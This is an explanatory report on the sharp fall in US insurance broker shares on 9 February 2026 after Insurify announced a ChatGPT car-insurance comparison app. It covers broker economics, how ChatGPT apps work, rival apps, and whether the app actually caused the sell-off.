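# The fall in insurance broker shares after Insurify's ChatGPT app, February 2026

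## What do insurance brokers do, and how do they earn their money?

On 9 February 2026, shares in the large US-listed insurance brokers fell sharply after Insurify, an online insurance agent, announced an app that compares car insurance prices inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Those brokers earn most of their money from businesses rather than from drivers.

An insurer takes on a risk and pays the claims in return for a price, called the premium. An insurance broker advises the buyer, looks for cover and negotiates the terms with insurers. It earns a commission or a fee and usually carries none of the risk. WTW (Willis Towers Watson), a large broker, places cover with about 2,500 insurers and does not insure any risks itself. An insurance agent is a licensed person or firm that sells policies for one or more insurers. In principle the broker acts for the buyer and the agent for the insurer,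 but many American firms do both jobs. Brown & Brown, for instance, describes itself in its *2025 Annual Report* as both an insurance agency and a wholesale broker.

The insurance industry also divides policies by who buys them. Personal lines are policies for individuals and households, mainly car and home insurance. Commercial lines are policies for businesses, ranging from standard policies for shops to policies written for a single multinational.

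### A car policy from enquiry to claim

A driver who wants car insurance can go to an insurer's website, an insurance agent, or a price comparison site, which shows several insurers' prices and earns money on sales or referrals. In each case she answers much the same questions about the car, her address and her driving record, and each insurer uses a formula to calculate her premium, which isn't negotiated. Ordinary car insurance is part of what the trade calls the admitted market, where, according to Ryan Specialty's *2025 Annual Report*, each state closely regulates prices and policy wording and the cover is largely uniform. Once she has decided how much cover she wants, she is mostly comparing prices. When she accepts a bindable quote, meaning a price and terms that the insurer will turn into a policy, she pays and the cover begins, often the same day.

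After a crash, a policyholder reports the damage to her insurer, whose claims adjuster assesses it before the insurer pays. An insurance agent may follow up on the claim for her but has no say in the decision. If she bought the policy through an agent, the insurer pays that agent a share of her premium. Brown & Brown notes that the insurer pays no commission to anyone outside the company when it sells a policy directly.

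### A company's insurance programme from enquiry to claim

A hypothetical furniture maker has 400 employees, 30 delivery vans and two factories, one of them on the Gulf coast. It needs cover for its buildings and vans, for injuries to workers and for lawsuits from customers, and probably also for cyberattacks and claims against its directors. These policies make up its insurance programme.

The broker starts work months before the client's old policies run out. Its staff collect data on the client's building values, payroll, sales and past claims, because insurers use measures like these to set commercial premiums. They advise the client on which losses it could absorb itself, which it should insure, and up to what limit. Then they send the file to several insurers. Each insurer's underwriters ask their own questions, set a price for this particular client and propose their own exclusions.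 The broker bargains with them over price and wording before presenting the competing offers to the client.

If the coastal factory is hard to place, the broker can turn to a wholesale broker, which serves other brokers rather than the final buyer and knows the insurers in the excess and surplus lines market. Insurers have much more freedom over prices and terms there than in the admitted market. The two brokers share the commission. According to Ryan Specialty, excess and surplus lines grew from 13.5% of US commercial premiums in 2010 to 25.7% in 2024.

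Once the client accepts, the insurers issue the policies, and the broker's staff check each one against what the insurer agreed. They also send invoices, issue the certificates that prove to a landlord or customer that the client is covered, and amend the policies when, for example, the client buys another van. Klauber, Hirsch and Bass (2026), analysts at the investment bank William Blair, describe this office work in *Insurance Distribution* as still highly manual, with much of the essential information sent by email in no standard format.

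If one of the factories burns, the company calls its broker, whose claims staff notify the insurers, help document the loss and argue the client's case if an insurer disputes part of it. The insurer still decides the claim and pays it. According to MarshBerry (2026), a firm that follows the listed brokers, brokers' managers say large clients rely on them for advice, negotiation and help with claims. The managers have an obvious interest in saying so, but their answer fits the sequence of work described here. The driver needs a price and a policy, while the furniture maker needs someone to describe its risks to people who have never seen its factories.

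### Commission and fee

A commission is a percentage of the premium. A fee is a sum that the client and broker agree on, sometimes in place of a commission. The table compares the two using hypothetical figures.

| Illustration | Premium | Income of the broker or insurance agent | Income if the premium falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car policy, 10% commission | $1,000 | $100 | $90 |
| Furniture maker's programme, 10% commission | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 |
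| Furniture maker's programme, fixed fee | $2,000,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

On these numbers, the furniture maker brings in as much commission as 2,000 drivers, but it also takes far more work. Commission also creates a conflict of interest, because a broker that negotiates the premium down by 10% cuts its own income by $20,000. A fixed fee removes that conflict, though the client may ask for a lower fee the next year.

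Brokers that publish the split earn most of their revenue from commissions. Arthur J. Gallagher, a broker to mid-sized companies, earned $8.0 billion of its $13.9 billion revenue in 2025 from commissions and $4.2 billion from fees, according to its segment accounts. More than a third of those fees came from handling claims, not from broking. At Brown & Brown, ordinary commissions made up about two thirds of revenue and fees a little over a fifth, according to *NOTE 2 Revenues*, edgar.tools' copy of the note to the company's accounts.

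Insurers also pay brokers supplemental commissions for reaching growth or production targets, and contingent commissions that depend mainly on how profitable the business turns out to be for the insurer. Brown & Brown earned $461 million from these two types of commission in 2025, about 8% of its revenue. Brokers also earn interest on clients' premiums, which they hold for a short time before passing them to the insurer. Klauber and colleagues call this income almost pure profit.

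### Why falling prices hurt, and what investors watch

Insurance prices move in cycles. In a soft market, insurers compete for business and prices fall, so a broker paid by commission earns less even if it keeps all its clients. WTW warns its shareholders that it does not set the premiums on which its commissions generally depend, and that its commissions rise and fall with them.

The premium is the rate, or price per unit of cover, multiplied by the amount of cover the client buys, so buying more cover can soften the effect of falling rates. If rates fall by 10% while the furniture maker's buildings, payroll and sales grow by 5%, its premium drops from $2 million to $1.89 million and the commission from $200,000 to $189,000. Inflation and a growing economy therefore help brokers even when rates are falling.

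Profit can fall faster than revenue because the broker does the same work for a smaller commission. Klauber and colleagues put the average adjusted operating margin of five large brokers at about 30% in 2025. At that margin, the broker spends $140,000 to earn $200,000 on the furniture maker's account, keeping $60,000. If the commission falls to $180,000 and costs stay the same, profit falls by a third, to $40,000. In practice some costs fall too, since the pay of the staff who win and keep clients varies with the business they bring in. The analysts estimate that such front-office costs take 25 to 30% of revenue. If these costs fell in proportion to the commission, the broker's profit on this account would still drop by about a quarter.

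Total revenue can hide all this, because large brokers constantly buy smaller ones. Investors therefore watch organic growth, which is revenue growth excluding acquisitions. Each broker has its own definition. Aon (2026), another large broker, also excludes currency movements and interest on clients' money. Revenue at its commercial insurance business rose by 7% in the last quarter of 2025, but organic growth was 6%, because currency movements added two points while business sales and other changes took away one. The gap was much wider at Brown & Brown, which made 43 acquisitions in 2025. Its revenue grew by 22.8% that year, but by only 2.8% organically. Its chief executive, Powell Brown, complained to shareholders that some investors place a "seemingly significant emphasis on organic growth alone".

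A share's price reflects the profits investors expect over many years. In June 2026, shares of the five brokers in the William Blair study cost on average about 14 times the earnings analysts expected for 2027, so most of the price depended on profits expected in later years. News about the distant future can therefore change a share's price today, even if it has no effect on this year's commissions.

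### The six large brokers

Six companies recur in the story of February 2026.

- **Marsh**, which traded as Marsh McLennan until 14 January 2026 and keeps Marsh & McLennan Companies as its legal name, is the largest of them, and as Marsh's *Annual Report 2025* sets out, it combines insurance broking with the benefits consultancy Mercer and the management consultancy Oliver Wyman.
- **Aon** pairs broking for businesses and insurers with advice on employee health plans, pensions and investments.
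- **Arthur J. Gallagher** began in 1927 as a one-person agency and, according to Morningstar's *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co*, a company profile, also handles claims for companies that choose to insure themselves.
- **WTW** came out of a merger of the broker Willis and the consultancy Towers Watson in 2016, and it counts 89% of the Fortune 1000, a ranking of the largest US companies, among its clients.
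- **Brown & Brown**, based in Florida, sells to businesses, public bodies and individuals through several hundred local offices.
- **Ryan Specialty** is a wholesale broker with no retail business of its own; Patrick Ryan, who had earlier founded Aon, started it in 2010.

The table breaks down their 2025 revenue. Reinsurance, which appears in two rows, is insurance that insurers buy to protect themselves. The WTW percentages come from edgar.tools' *Note 4 Revenue*, a copy of a note to the company's accounts.

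| Broker | Revenue, 2025 | Broking and related insurance work | Consulting and other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | $27.0 billion | 64%: insurance 54%, reinsurance 10% | 36%: Mercer 23%, management consulting 13% |
| Aon | $17.2 billion | 66%: commercial insurance 49%, reinsurance 16% | 34%: health 22%, pensions and investments 12% |
| Gallagher | $13.9 billion | 87% | 13%, chiefly claims handling |
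| WTW | $9.7 billion | 45%: risk and insurance 36%, health and other benefits 9% | Consulting 34%, outsourced administration 12%, the rest other income |
| Brown & Brown | $5.9 billion | Retail 59%, specialty distribution 41% | No separate figure |
| Ryan Specialty | Just over $3.0 billion | Wholesale broking 53%, underwriting on insurers' behalf 47% | No separate figure |

Some rows total a point more or less than 100% because of rounding, and the last two rows give shares of commissions and fees, which make up nearly all of those companies' revenue. The companies also classify their businesses differently. Marsh counts Mercer's health business as consulting, though that business earns most of its money from commissions on the policies it places for employers. Gallagher's 87% includes everything the company counts as brokerage. Despite these differences, it is safe to conclude that Marsh,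 Aon and WTW depend on consulting and benefits work for a third or more of their revenue, and that the other three earn most of theirs from insurance.

None of these breakdowns has a separate line for personal insurance, the kind that Insurify's app compares, but the companies do sell some. Marsh serves wealthy individuals and family offices, and also sells policies through organisations that offer them to their customers or members. WTW runs a marketplace where retired Americans choose health cover. Ryan Specialty arranges personal policies for hard-to-place risks. Brown & Brown sells home and car insurance, although it is winding down one programme for private cars and motorcycles.

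Brown & Brown comes closest to estimating how much business an online seller might take. It told shareholders that the effect of internet sales is difficult to quantify, but that it expects the risk to be limited to individuals with a single type of policy and small businesses with simple insurance. It said these customers together make up a small portion of its two divisions.

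## What did Insurify launch, and what could it do?

Insurify sells the simple personal policies that Brown & Brown thought most exposed to the internet. The privately held company, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, runs a price comparison site and is an online insurance agent licensed in all 50 states and Washington, D.C. Visitors to its website can compare car, home, renters and pet insurance and buy a policy online or with help from a licensed agent. In its press release, reproduced in full in Motive Partners' *Insurify Launches Industry-First ChatGPT Insurance Comparison App* (2026), the company reports more than 500 connections to insurers and 196 million quotes since 2016.

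Insurify says in its guide to the ChatGPT app that it earns a commission only when someone buys a policy based on its quotes. The app could therefore make money only by bringing buyers to Insurify's website.

### From a question to a policy

In February 2026, a driver who wanted to try the app had to find Insurify's page in ChatGPT's app directory, select "Connect", open a new chat, type "@Insurify" and write a request in ordinary English. Insurify encouraged users to give their location, vehicle, age, credit history, driving record and the amount of cover they wanted, and said that more detail would make the estimates more accurate. But a request could be very short. One of the company's examples mentions only a 2016 Honda CR-V and Phoenix.

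The app then showed estimated prices from several insurers in her area side by side, along with information about their service, discounts and policy options. It also drew on more than 70,000 customer reviews, so she could ask whether Allstate or Liberty Mutual was better in Texas.

No insurer had priced the driver's policy at this stage. According to the press release, the app used Insurify's own database of more than 196 million car insurance quotes. Insurify gives the same figure for all the quotes it has supplied since 2016, including those for homes and pets, so the number of car quotes may be lower. The driver was presumably seeing roughly what insurers had quoted to people like her. The price was an estimate that no insurer had to honour.

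Giorgos Zacharia, Insurify's co-founder and co-chief executive, told Insurance Journal (2026) in March that the app gave estimates instead of real-time quotes because of privacy and security concerns about personal information. A firm price depends on details that identify the driver and let an insurer check her record, and many people would hesitate to type those into a chatbot. Insurify promised that the app stored nothing unless the user went on to Insurify's website, but this promise did not cover OpenAI's handling of the data.

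So the driver had to leave ChatGPT to get a quote she could accept. On Insurify's website, which connects directly to insurers' systems, she could get full quotes, choose one and buy the policy, with Insurify acting as the insurance agent. The February app moved only the initial rough comparison into the chat. Insurify did not add real-time quotes there until August 2026, in a version it calls a plugin.

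The app didn't remove the middleman either. Disintermediation means that buyers and sellers deal directly, but a driver who followed this route to the end still bought through an insurance agent. If she had previously used a local agent, Insurify would now collect the commission, which is a real threat to the local agent but replaces one intermediary with another.

The app was also limited to car insurance, although Insurify's website covers home and pet insurance too. It offered nothing to a business such as the furniture maker.

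### How an outside service works inside ChatGPT

A ChatGPT app is another company's service that runs inside a ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI launched the first ones on 6 October 2025 with seven partners, including Expedia, Spotify and the property site Zillow, according to its *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025). On 17 December, OpenAI invited other developers to submit apps for review and opened a directory where users could search for them. It said in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) that it would gradually release the first approved apps in the new year. Insurify was therefore early, and described its app as one of the first 100.

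ChatGPT connects to companies such as Insurify through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that the standard was meant to spare developers from building a custom connection for every new source of data. Connecting five chatbots to 20 services, for example, could take 100 custom connections. With a common standard, each chatbot and each service needs to support the protocol only once, for a total of 25 implementations. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares the protocol to a USB-C port, which fits many devices.

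An app's developer runs a server and gives ChatGPT a list of the server's functions, describing what each one does and what inputs it needs. A function for car insurance estimates might need a location, a car model and the driver's age. When a user makes a request, ChatGPT picks the function that fits, takes the inputs from her message and sends them to the server. The server works out the answer, and ChatGPT shows it in the chat, sometimes in an interactive panel designed by the developer. When a user first connects an app, ChatGPT shows her what data the developer may receive.

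The Insurify app was only partly new. ChatGPT handled the conversation, but the prices came from Insurify, which had been comparing car insurance for a decade. Any comparison site with a similar stock of quotes could build the same thing. Zacharia told Ross (2026), a reporter at S&P Global Market Intelligence, that "we just happen to be the first ones" and that many others would produce their own versions.

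OpenAI had planned for ChatGPT to suggest apps during relevant conversations. Its October announcement gave the example of suggesting Zillow to someone discussing buying a home. In December the company was still experimenting with such suggestions, and the reliable ways to start an app were to type "@" with its name or select it from a menu.

Little had changed by the spring. Divine interviewed Raphaël Vullierme on 23 March for *Stock Shock*, an article for actuaries. Vullierme co-founded WaniWani, which builds insurance apps for chatbots. He said that ChatGPT's suggestions were "not working very well" and that users had to install an app or name it with "@". His admission is more believable because his business gave him a reason to overstate how easy the apps were to find. A driver who simply asked ChatGPT how to pay less for car insurance would probably not have seen Insurify's app. The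 press release mentioned ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, but far fewer people would have known to type the name of an insurance agent.

OpenAI's rules were also an obstacle to selling insurance inside the chat. In December, OpenAI allowed developers to send users to their own websites to complete purchases of physical goods. Its April 2026 developer rules still limited commerce in apps to physical goods and barred the sale of digital products and services. An insurance policy is not a physical good, so it seems Insurify could not have sold one in ChatGPT even if it had solved the privacy problem.

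### The apps from Tuio and Experian

On 9 February, the day Insurify announced its app, the Spanish company Tuio announced one for home insurance. Araullo (2026), in *OpenAI greenlights insurance quotes within ChatGPT*, describes Tuio as a Madrid business founded in 2021 that sells home, life and pet insurance online and has more than 45,000 customers. Tuio is a managing general agent, a firm that sells and administers policies on behalf of an insurer, which carries the risk, though much of the press called Tuio itself an insurer. Carrier Management, a trade publication, found a reference on Tuio's website to an agreement with the insurer Allianz Direct. WaniWani supplied the software that linked Tuio to ChatGPT.

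Tuio made bolder claims for its app than Insurify did. It said the app returned an accurate, personalised quote from a regulated insurer in real time, without the customer leaving the chat, Insurance Times reported. The companies behind the app added that customers would soon be able to buy a policy in the chat too.

Tuio described the same app far more cautiously in its ChatGPT directory entry, which Carrier Management read. Users told the app about their home, such as a rented 75-square-metre flat in Madrid, and received a "non-binding policy outline". They could ask what a clause meant or change the limits and see how the cover changed. If they wanted to continue, the app asked for more details and gave them a price estimate. They had to go to Tuio's own sales channels for an official quote or a policy.

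The two accounts agree only if "quote" in the announcement means an indicative price. The directory entry is the better source, because Tuio wrote it for people who would use the app and might rely on its figures. Purchases inside the chat were still only planned, and OpenAI's rules on physical goods did not seem to allow them. Unlike Insurify's app, Tuio's let users adjust a policy and study its terms. But it covered only Tuio's own insurance, and according to Divine it was not available to users in the United States.

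The credit-reporting company Experian had a third app. Users entered only a ZIP code and, according to Experian (2026), could compare estimated rates from more than 37 insurers. Experian's directory listing called these estimates localised starting points, not final prices. To get a personalised quote, users went to Experian's website, where a licensed subsidiary sells the policies. Experian hoped eventually to let customers move towards bindable cover within ChatGPT.

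| App, February 2026 | Country | Estimate or bindable quote in ChatGPT | Where the purchase happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurify, car insurance | United States | Estimate, from several insurers | Insurify's website |
| Tuio, home insurance | Spain | Estimate, with a non-binding policy outline | Tuio's own sales channels |
| Experian, car insurance | United States | Estimate, based on ZIP code | Experian's website |

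### Who was first, and when?

News reports give different dates for the launch of Insurify's app. *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the company told Bloomberg the app launched on 3 February. Ross wrote that the press announcement followed on Monday 9 February, before the stock market opened. Agency Checklists reported the news the same day in *Insurify Launches ChatGPT App for Car Insurance Comparison and Quote Estimates* (2026).

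Some later accounts merged the two events. ProgramBusiness' *Insurify Launches ChatGPT-Based Insurance Comparison Application* (2026) gave 9 February as the day the app became available, while Insurance Journal (2026) wrote on 23 February that news of it had broken on 3 February. The earlier launch date is more credible because Tuio and WaniWani, which had no stake in Insurify's timetable, wrote on 9 February that OpenAI had approved Insurify's app the week before. Drivers could therefore use the app for six days before the company announced it to the press.

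Insurify claimed the first insurance app in OpenAI's directory. Tuio and WaniWani claimed the first app from an "insurance provider", a term that distinguishes Tuio from a comparison site that sells other companies' policies. Both claims can be true if a managing general agent such as Tuio counts as an insurance provider. Tuio's side acknowledged that Insurify's app was approved first, though FinTech Global's *Tuio and WaniWani bring real-time home insurance quoting to ChatGPT* reversed the order, apparently by mistake. WaniWani later took credit for the first insurance app inside ChatGPT on a recruitment page, *Building the Future of AI Distribution*, but its own announcement contradicts this.

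Experian's place in the order is less certain. Experian issued its press release on 12 February, but Carrier Management had found the app in the directory two days earlier. The company did not claim to be first. Carrier Management could not get a statement from OpenAI to settle the question, so Insurify's claim to be first remains unconfirmed against Experian, though it is well supported against Tuio.

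There is also some confusion about what OpenAI said. InsurTech Insights' *OpenAI Approves First Insurer-Built AI App on ChatGPT* credited OpenAI with saying that "for the first time, an insurance provider can distribute its products" inside an AI platform. FinTech Global, which cites InsurTech Insights, repeated the attribution. Divine then wrote that OpenAI had "boasted" of this in a statement.

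The words almost certainly came from Tuio and WaniWani. Insurance Edge's *OpenAI Approves First AI App by an Insurer on ChatGPT* appears to reproduce their press release nearly in full, and it contains the same sentences without attributing them to OpenAI. Wells (2026), in *OpenAI approves insurer-built AI app on ChatGPT*, credited other passages from the same text to Tuio. The content also suggests that the two companies wrote it. The text promotes WaniWani's data on online insurance sales and announces that a dozen more insurance apps are awaiting approval, several of them from WaniWani's customers and partners. It also advertises that the technology works with Anthropic's Claude and mentions the prospect of Google's Gemini opening up to outside apps, and OpenAI would have had little reason to publicise its rivals in a statement about ChatGPT.

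The difference mattered to investors reading the news that Monday, because a statement from OpenAI would have suggested that the maker of ChatGPT was itself promoting a move into insurance sales. OpenAI had approved apps through a review process open to developers in any trade, and approval did not amount to a partnership. Experian stated at the end of its own press release that OpenAI was not affiliated with its app and had not endorsed it.

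## What happened to the shares on 9 February and in the days after?

Shares of the six large brokers fell by between 7% and 12% on Monday, while the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, rose by 0.5%. Divine notes that the Dow Jones Industrial Average closed at a record high that day.

| Share or index | Close, Friday 6 February | Close, Monday 9 February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
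| WTW | $330.04 | $290.09 | −12.1% |
| Gallagher | $241.58 | $217.79 | −9.8% |
| Aon | $342.05 | $310.34 | −9.3% |
| Ryan Specialty | $47.52 | $43.78 | −7.9% |
| Marsh | $185.04 | $171.14 | −7.5% |
| Brown & Brown | $73.76 | $68.67 | −6.9% |
| MarshBerry's index of US brokers | | | −8.9% |
| S&P 500 Insurance index | | | −3.9% |
| S&P 500 | | 6,964.82 | +0.5% |

Most of the Friday prices in the table are calculated from Monday's close and the percentage fall, so they may be off by a few cents.

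Falls of this size are rare for these companies. WTW had its worst session since 20 November 2008, when it lost 13.18% during the financial crisis, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Willis Towers Watson Down Nearly 13%, on Pace for Largest Percent Decrease* (2026). Gallagher had not fallen so far in a day since March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Aon had only nine other falls of 9% or more in 25 years, according to *Disruption vs. interruption* (2026), from the trading platform E*TRADE.

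About 2 million WTW shares changed hands, three times the recent daily average, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Willis Towers Watson PLC Stock Slides 12.1%, Underperforms Peers* (2026). Volumes at Gallagher and Brown & Brown were nearly double their averages.

Two of the brokers' shares had been falling long before Monday. Dow Jones Newswires' *Brown & Brown Inc. Stock Slides 6.9%, Outperforms Peers* (2026) reported that Brown & Brown closed 45.4% below its 12-month high, but it had already been about 41% below that high on Friday. Gallagher went from 31% below its high to 38% below. WTW's shares had held up much better until Monday, when they went from about 6% below their high to almost 18% below.

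Shares in smaller companies also fell. Goosehead, an insurance agency focused on personal lines, lost 13.18%, more than any of the six large brokers, and TWFG, another agency, lost 7.56%, according to the price table in Insurance Journal's *National News* (2026).

### Gallagher or Aon?

Published accounts disagree about whether Gallagher or Aon fell further. Hughes, reporting for Bloomberg, gave 9.9% for Gallagher and 9.3% for Aon. Divine, in the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, gave 9.3% for Gallagher and 9.9% for Aon.

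The prices show that Hughes was right. Gallagher was trading at $219.52 during Monday's session, down $22.06, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Arthur J. Gallagher Down Over 9%, on Pace for Largest Percent Decrease* (2026), so it must have closed at $241.58 on Friday. It closed on Monday at $217.79, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. Stock Falls 9.8%, Underperforms Peers* (2026). The fall was 9.85%, which explains why some reports give 9.8% and others 9.9%. Aon fell by 9.27%.

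The mistake probably started with MarshBerry's *Is AI rewriting the rules of insurance distribution and valuation?* (2026), which also swaps the two brokers. Divine's article includes MarshBerry's index figure, so Divine had probably seen MarshBerry's list.

### Why the insurance index fell by less than half as much

The S&P 500 Insurance index dropped 3.9%, its largest fall since October 2025, but the brokers' shares fell much more. The index fell less because it consists mostly of insurers, and many of their shares barely moved. Progressive, one of the largest US car insurers, fell 0.38%, and the life insurer MetLife fell 0.1%, but Aflac, which sells health and life cover, lost 3.37%.

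The index is an average that gives larger companies more weight. Suppose, for illustration, that brokers made up 30% of its value. An 8.9% fall in their shares would take about 2.7 points off the index. The other 1.2 points of the index's 3.9% fall would have to come from insurers, whose shares would have fallen by about 1.8% on average. So investors did sell some insurers, but far less heavily than they sold brokers. Describing the day as a 3.9% fall in "insurance stocks" is therefore misleading, because hardly any company in the index fell by close to that amount.

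### How much market value did the brokers lose?

WTW's share price fell by $39.95, and the company had about 96 million shares, so its market value was roughly $3.8 billion lower on Monday evening than on Friday. For most shareholders this was a loss on paper, because only about 2% of the shares changed hands that day. The price in those trades set the value of all the rest.

Estimates for the whole sector are harder to trace. Robinson (2026), in *The February 9 Fallacy*, an article on the University of Wisconsin business school's website, put the loss at more than $20 billion without showing a calculation. The same calculation for the five largest brokers, using rounded share counts, can test that figure. Aon had about 212 million shares, based on its October market value of $60.83 billion and share price of $286.78 in MarketBeat's *AON (AON) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2026).

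| Broker | Fall per share | Shares, approximately | Market value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | $13.90 | 490 million | $6.8 billion |
| Aon | $31.71 | 212 million | $6.7 billion |
| Gallagher | $23.79 | 257 million | $6.1 billion |
| WTW | $39.95 | 96 million | $3.8 billion |
| Brown & Brown | $5.09 | 340 million | $1.7 billion |

The total is about $25 billion, so "more than $20 billion" is correct. Including Ryan Specialty and the smaller agencies would raise it. On these figures, the five brokers together lost 8.9% of their value, the same percentage as MarshBerry's index, which covers these five and the smaller Baldwin Group. This suggests the rounded share counts are close enough.

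Robinson also called the day the sector's most significant sell-off since the 2008 financial crisis. That description fits WTW's shares, but Gallagher's fell 15.24% in a single day in March 2020.

### Australia and Europe on 10 February

The selling spread to other countries as their markets opened on Tuesday. In Australia, the brokers Steadfast and AUB fell 9.5% and 6.1%, according to Market Matters' *Insurance stocks*, an investment commentary that linked the falls to the losses in the United States. Australia's main share index, the ASX 200, ended the day almost unchanged, according to The Economic Times' *S&P/ASX 200 edges lower as Australian shares end flat* (2026).

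Australian insurers' shares fell much more that day than those of American insurers. Insurance Australia Group fell 6.2%, slightly more than the broker AUB, while Suncorp fell 4.2% and QBE 3.4%.

Shares fell less in Europe. The insurance section of the STOXX 600, an index of large European companies, was down by as much as 1.9% early in the morning, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. By mid-afternoon in London the fall had narrowed to 1.3%, but insurance was still the worst-performing sector, while the wider index was flat. Masoni and Raitano (2026), in *European insurer stocks slide after AI concerns hit US rivals*, listed the insurer Hiscox among the steepest fallers, at 3.7%. Mapfre, Admiral, Aviva and AXA were down by between 1.6% and 3%.

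Shares in price comparison sites fell more than those of the insurers. Mony Group, which owns the British site Moneysupermarket, was down 12% when Masoni and Raitano wrote. Coatsworth (2026), in *AI disruption fears hit shares in Moneysupermarket and GoCompare*, reported a 13% fall, to the lowest price in 13 years. The two figures probably come from different times of day. Mony fell about as much as WTW had on Monday, and its business is much closer to Insurify's than WTW's is. Future, which owns the rival site GoCompare, fell between 3% and 4%, but it also publishes magazines and depends less on price comparison.

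### The rest of the week in the United States

The S&P 500 Insurance index opened about 0.9% higher on Tuesday, and WTW, Aon and Gallagher all rose in early trading. Aon finished the day higher, but E*TRADE noted that WTW and Gallagher did not rebound that day.

By Thursday the brokers' shares had gone in different directions. The table compares their closing prices with those of the previous Friday, the last trading day before Insurify's press announcement. It also includes Goosehead, because one widely repeated figure depends on it.

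| Company | Close, 6 February | Close, 9 February | Close, 12 February | Change over the four trading days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goosehead | $66.17 | $57.45 | $52.35 | −20.9% |
| Gallagher | $241.58 | $217.79 | About $204.70 | −15.3% |
| WTW | $330.04 | $290.09 | $282.98 | −14.3% |
| Ryan Specialty | $47.52 | $43.78 | $44.38 | −6.6% |
| Brown & Brown | $73.76 | $68.67 | $69.53 | −5.7% |

WTW's Thursday price comes from ChartExchange's *Willis Towers Watson Public Limited Company* (2026). Gallagher's is an estimate based on an S&P Global percentage that needs some correction.

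Ross (2026), writing for S&P Global, reported that Gallagher had dropped 17.9% "this week" as of Thursday's close, WTW 10.9% and Brown & Brown 3.6%. The figures for WTW and Brown & Brown are too small to be falls from Friday 6 February. WTW did fall 10.9% from its close of about $317.47 a week earlier, on 30 January, to $282.98 on Thursday, so Ross's figures seem to cover nine trading days instead of four. They include the week before the announcement, when WTW's shares rose by 4% and Gallagher's fell by 3%. Taking 17.9% off Gallagher's 30 January price gives about $204.70, which is 15.3% below its 6 February price, and that 15.3% is a better measure of the fall after the announcement.

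The same problem affects the most quoted number for the week, a 10.7% fall in S&P's index of US insurance brokers. Weighting Ross's five share falls by the companies' market values also gives about 10.7%, so the index figure very probably starts on 30 January as well. The early rise at WTW partly offset the early fall at Gallagher, so the figure is still a fair but imprecise guide to the loss after the announcement.

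Ross's comparison with the wider market is more useful. Over the same period the S&P 500 fell by 1.5%, and S&P's wider US insurance index, which includes the brokers, fell by only 1.3%. If brokers make up more than about an eighth of that index, their losses alone would more than account for its fall, and the insurers as a group must have gained. Monday's selling also hit some insurers, but by Thursday the damage was confined to the brokers.

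Goosehead was the only broker whose shares fell by about 25%. They were trading at $49.20 on Wednesday afternoon, about 25% below Friday's close. Alpert wrote that day in *The Latest AI Selloff*, an article for the financial weekly Barron's, that shares of the biggest insurance brokers "sank as much as 25%", but Goosehead is a small agency next to Marsh or Aon. Brown & Brown and Ryan Specialty fell by similar amounts, closing on Wednesday about 9.1% and 9.4% below their prices of the previous Friday. Alpert had grouped Brown & Brown with Goosehead as a company involved in personal lines, and contrasted them with commercial brokers such as Ryan Specialty, which he 
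said had lost only around 5%.

Brown & Brown and Ryan Specialty recovered somewhat on Thursday, rising by 3.75% and 3.09% according to Insurance Journal, while Goosehead gained 5.75%. Brown & Brown (2026) announced the same day that it would buy back $250 million of its own shares through Bank of America, under a $1.5 billion programme its board had approved in October. A buyback tends to support the share price because it divides the profits among fewer shares. But it cannot fully explain Thursday's rise, as Ryan Specialty and Goosehead rose without one.

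Shares in companies built on technology also fell that week. Lemonade, an insurer that sells online and advertises its use of AI, fell 9.53% on Thursday, while the brokers in Insurance Journal's table rose.

WTW began to recover a day later. At midday on Friday 13 February its shares were up 3% at $291.42. That was slightly above Monday's close, but still almost 12% below the price before the announcement.

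## Was the app the cause of the fall?

Insurify's announcement probably helps explain why the brokers' shares fell when they did, but it is a poor explanation for how far they fell. The app compared car insurance prices, and car insurance is at most a small part of what the large brokers sell. Tuio announced its own insurance app the same morning. Investors had also spent the previous week selling shares in software and data companies because of new tools from Anthropic, and the brokers' growth had been slowing for months.

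### Insurify's announcement

The best reason to blame the app is the timing. Insurify issued its press release before the New York market opened on 9 February. The brokers' shares then fell while the rest of the market rose, so investors had changed their minds about brokers in particular. Hughes linked the fall to the app in Bloomberg's report that day, and Reuters gave the same explanation later that week in *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI* (2026). Reuters wrote that Insurify released the tool on Monday, 9 February, but the app had been live since 3 February, so the link was less close than Reuters made it look.

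Matthew Palazola, an insurance analyst at Bloomberg's research arm, was more careful, telling Hughes that "there could be concerns about the new Insurify tool and Anthropic's new AI tools". He did not say that anyone had sold shares because of either. He added that the tools might threaten some of the brokers' consulting work, but he expected them to make brokers more productive and saw no threat to the brokers' existence. An app that compares car insurance has no bearing on consulting, so he must have meant Anthropic's tools when he mentioned that work.

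If the app itself had frightened investors, they could have sold during the four trading days before Monday. In the week it went live, WTW's shares rose while Gallagher's fell, which does not look like a shock to all brokers. But investors can easily miss an entry in an app directory, while a press release reaches many of them at once.

Share prices also reacted late to R1, a cheap and capable AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. According to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, once figures on the model's use and outside analyses had circulated. The six-day gap before the brokers' shares fell is therefore evidence against the app's launch as the trigger, but not against the announcement.

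It is harder to explain why news about car insurance would hurt companies that mostly serve businesses. Cindy Chen, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, raised this point with Ross. She thought investors feared that AI might one day replace brokers in their main lines of business, and that even this fear was probably overdone.

The pattern of losses mostly supports her. If investors had been worried about lost commissions on car insurance, the companies that depend most on those commissions should have fallen furthest. Goosehead, a personal lines agency, did fall furthest, but WTW, which serves large companies, fell almost as far, and Brown & Brown, which sells home and car insurance, fell least of the six large brokers.

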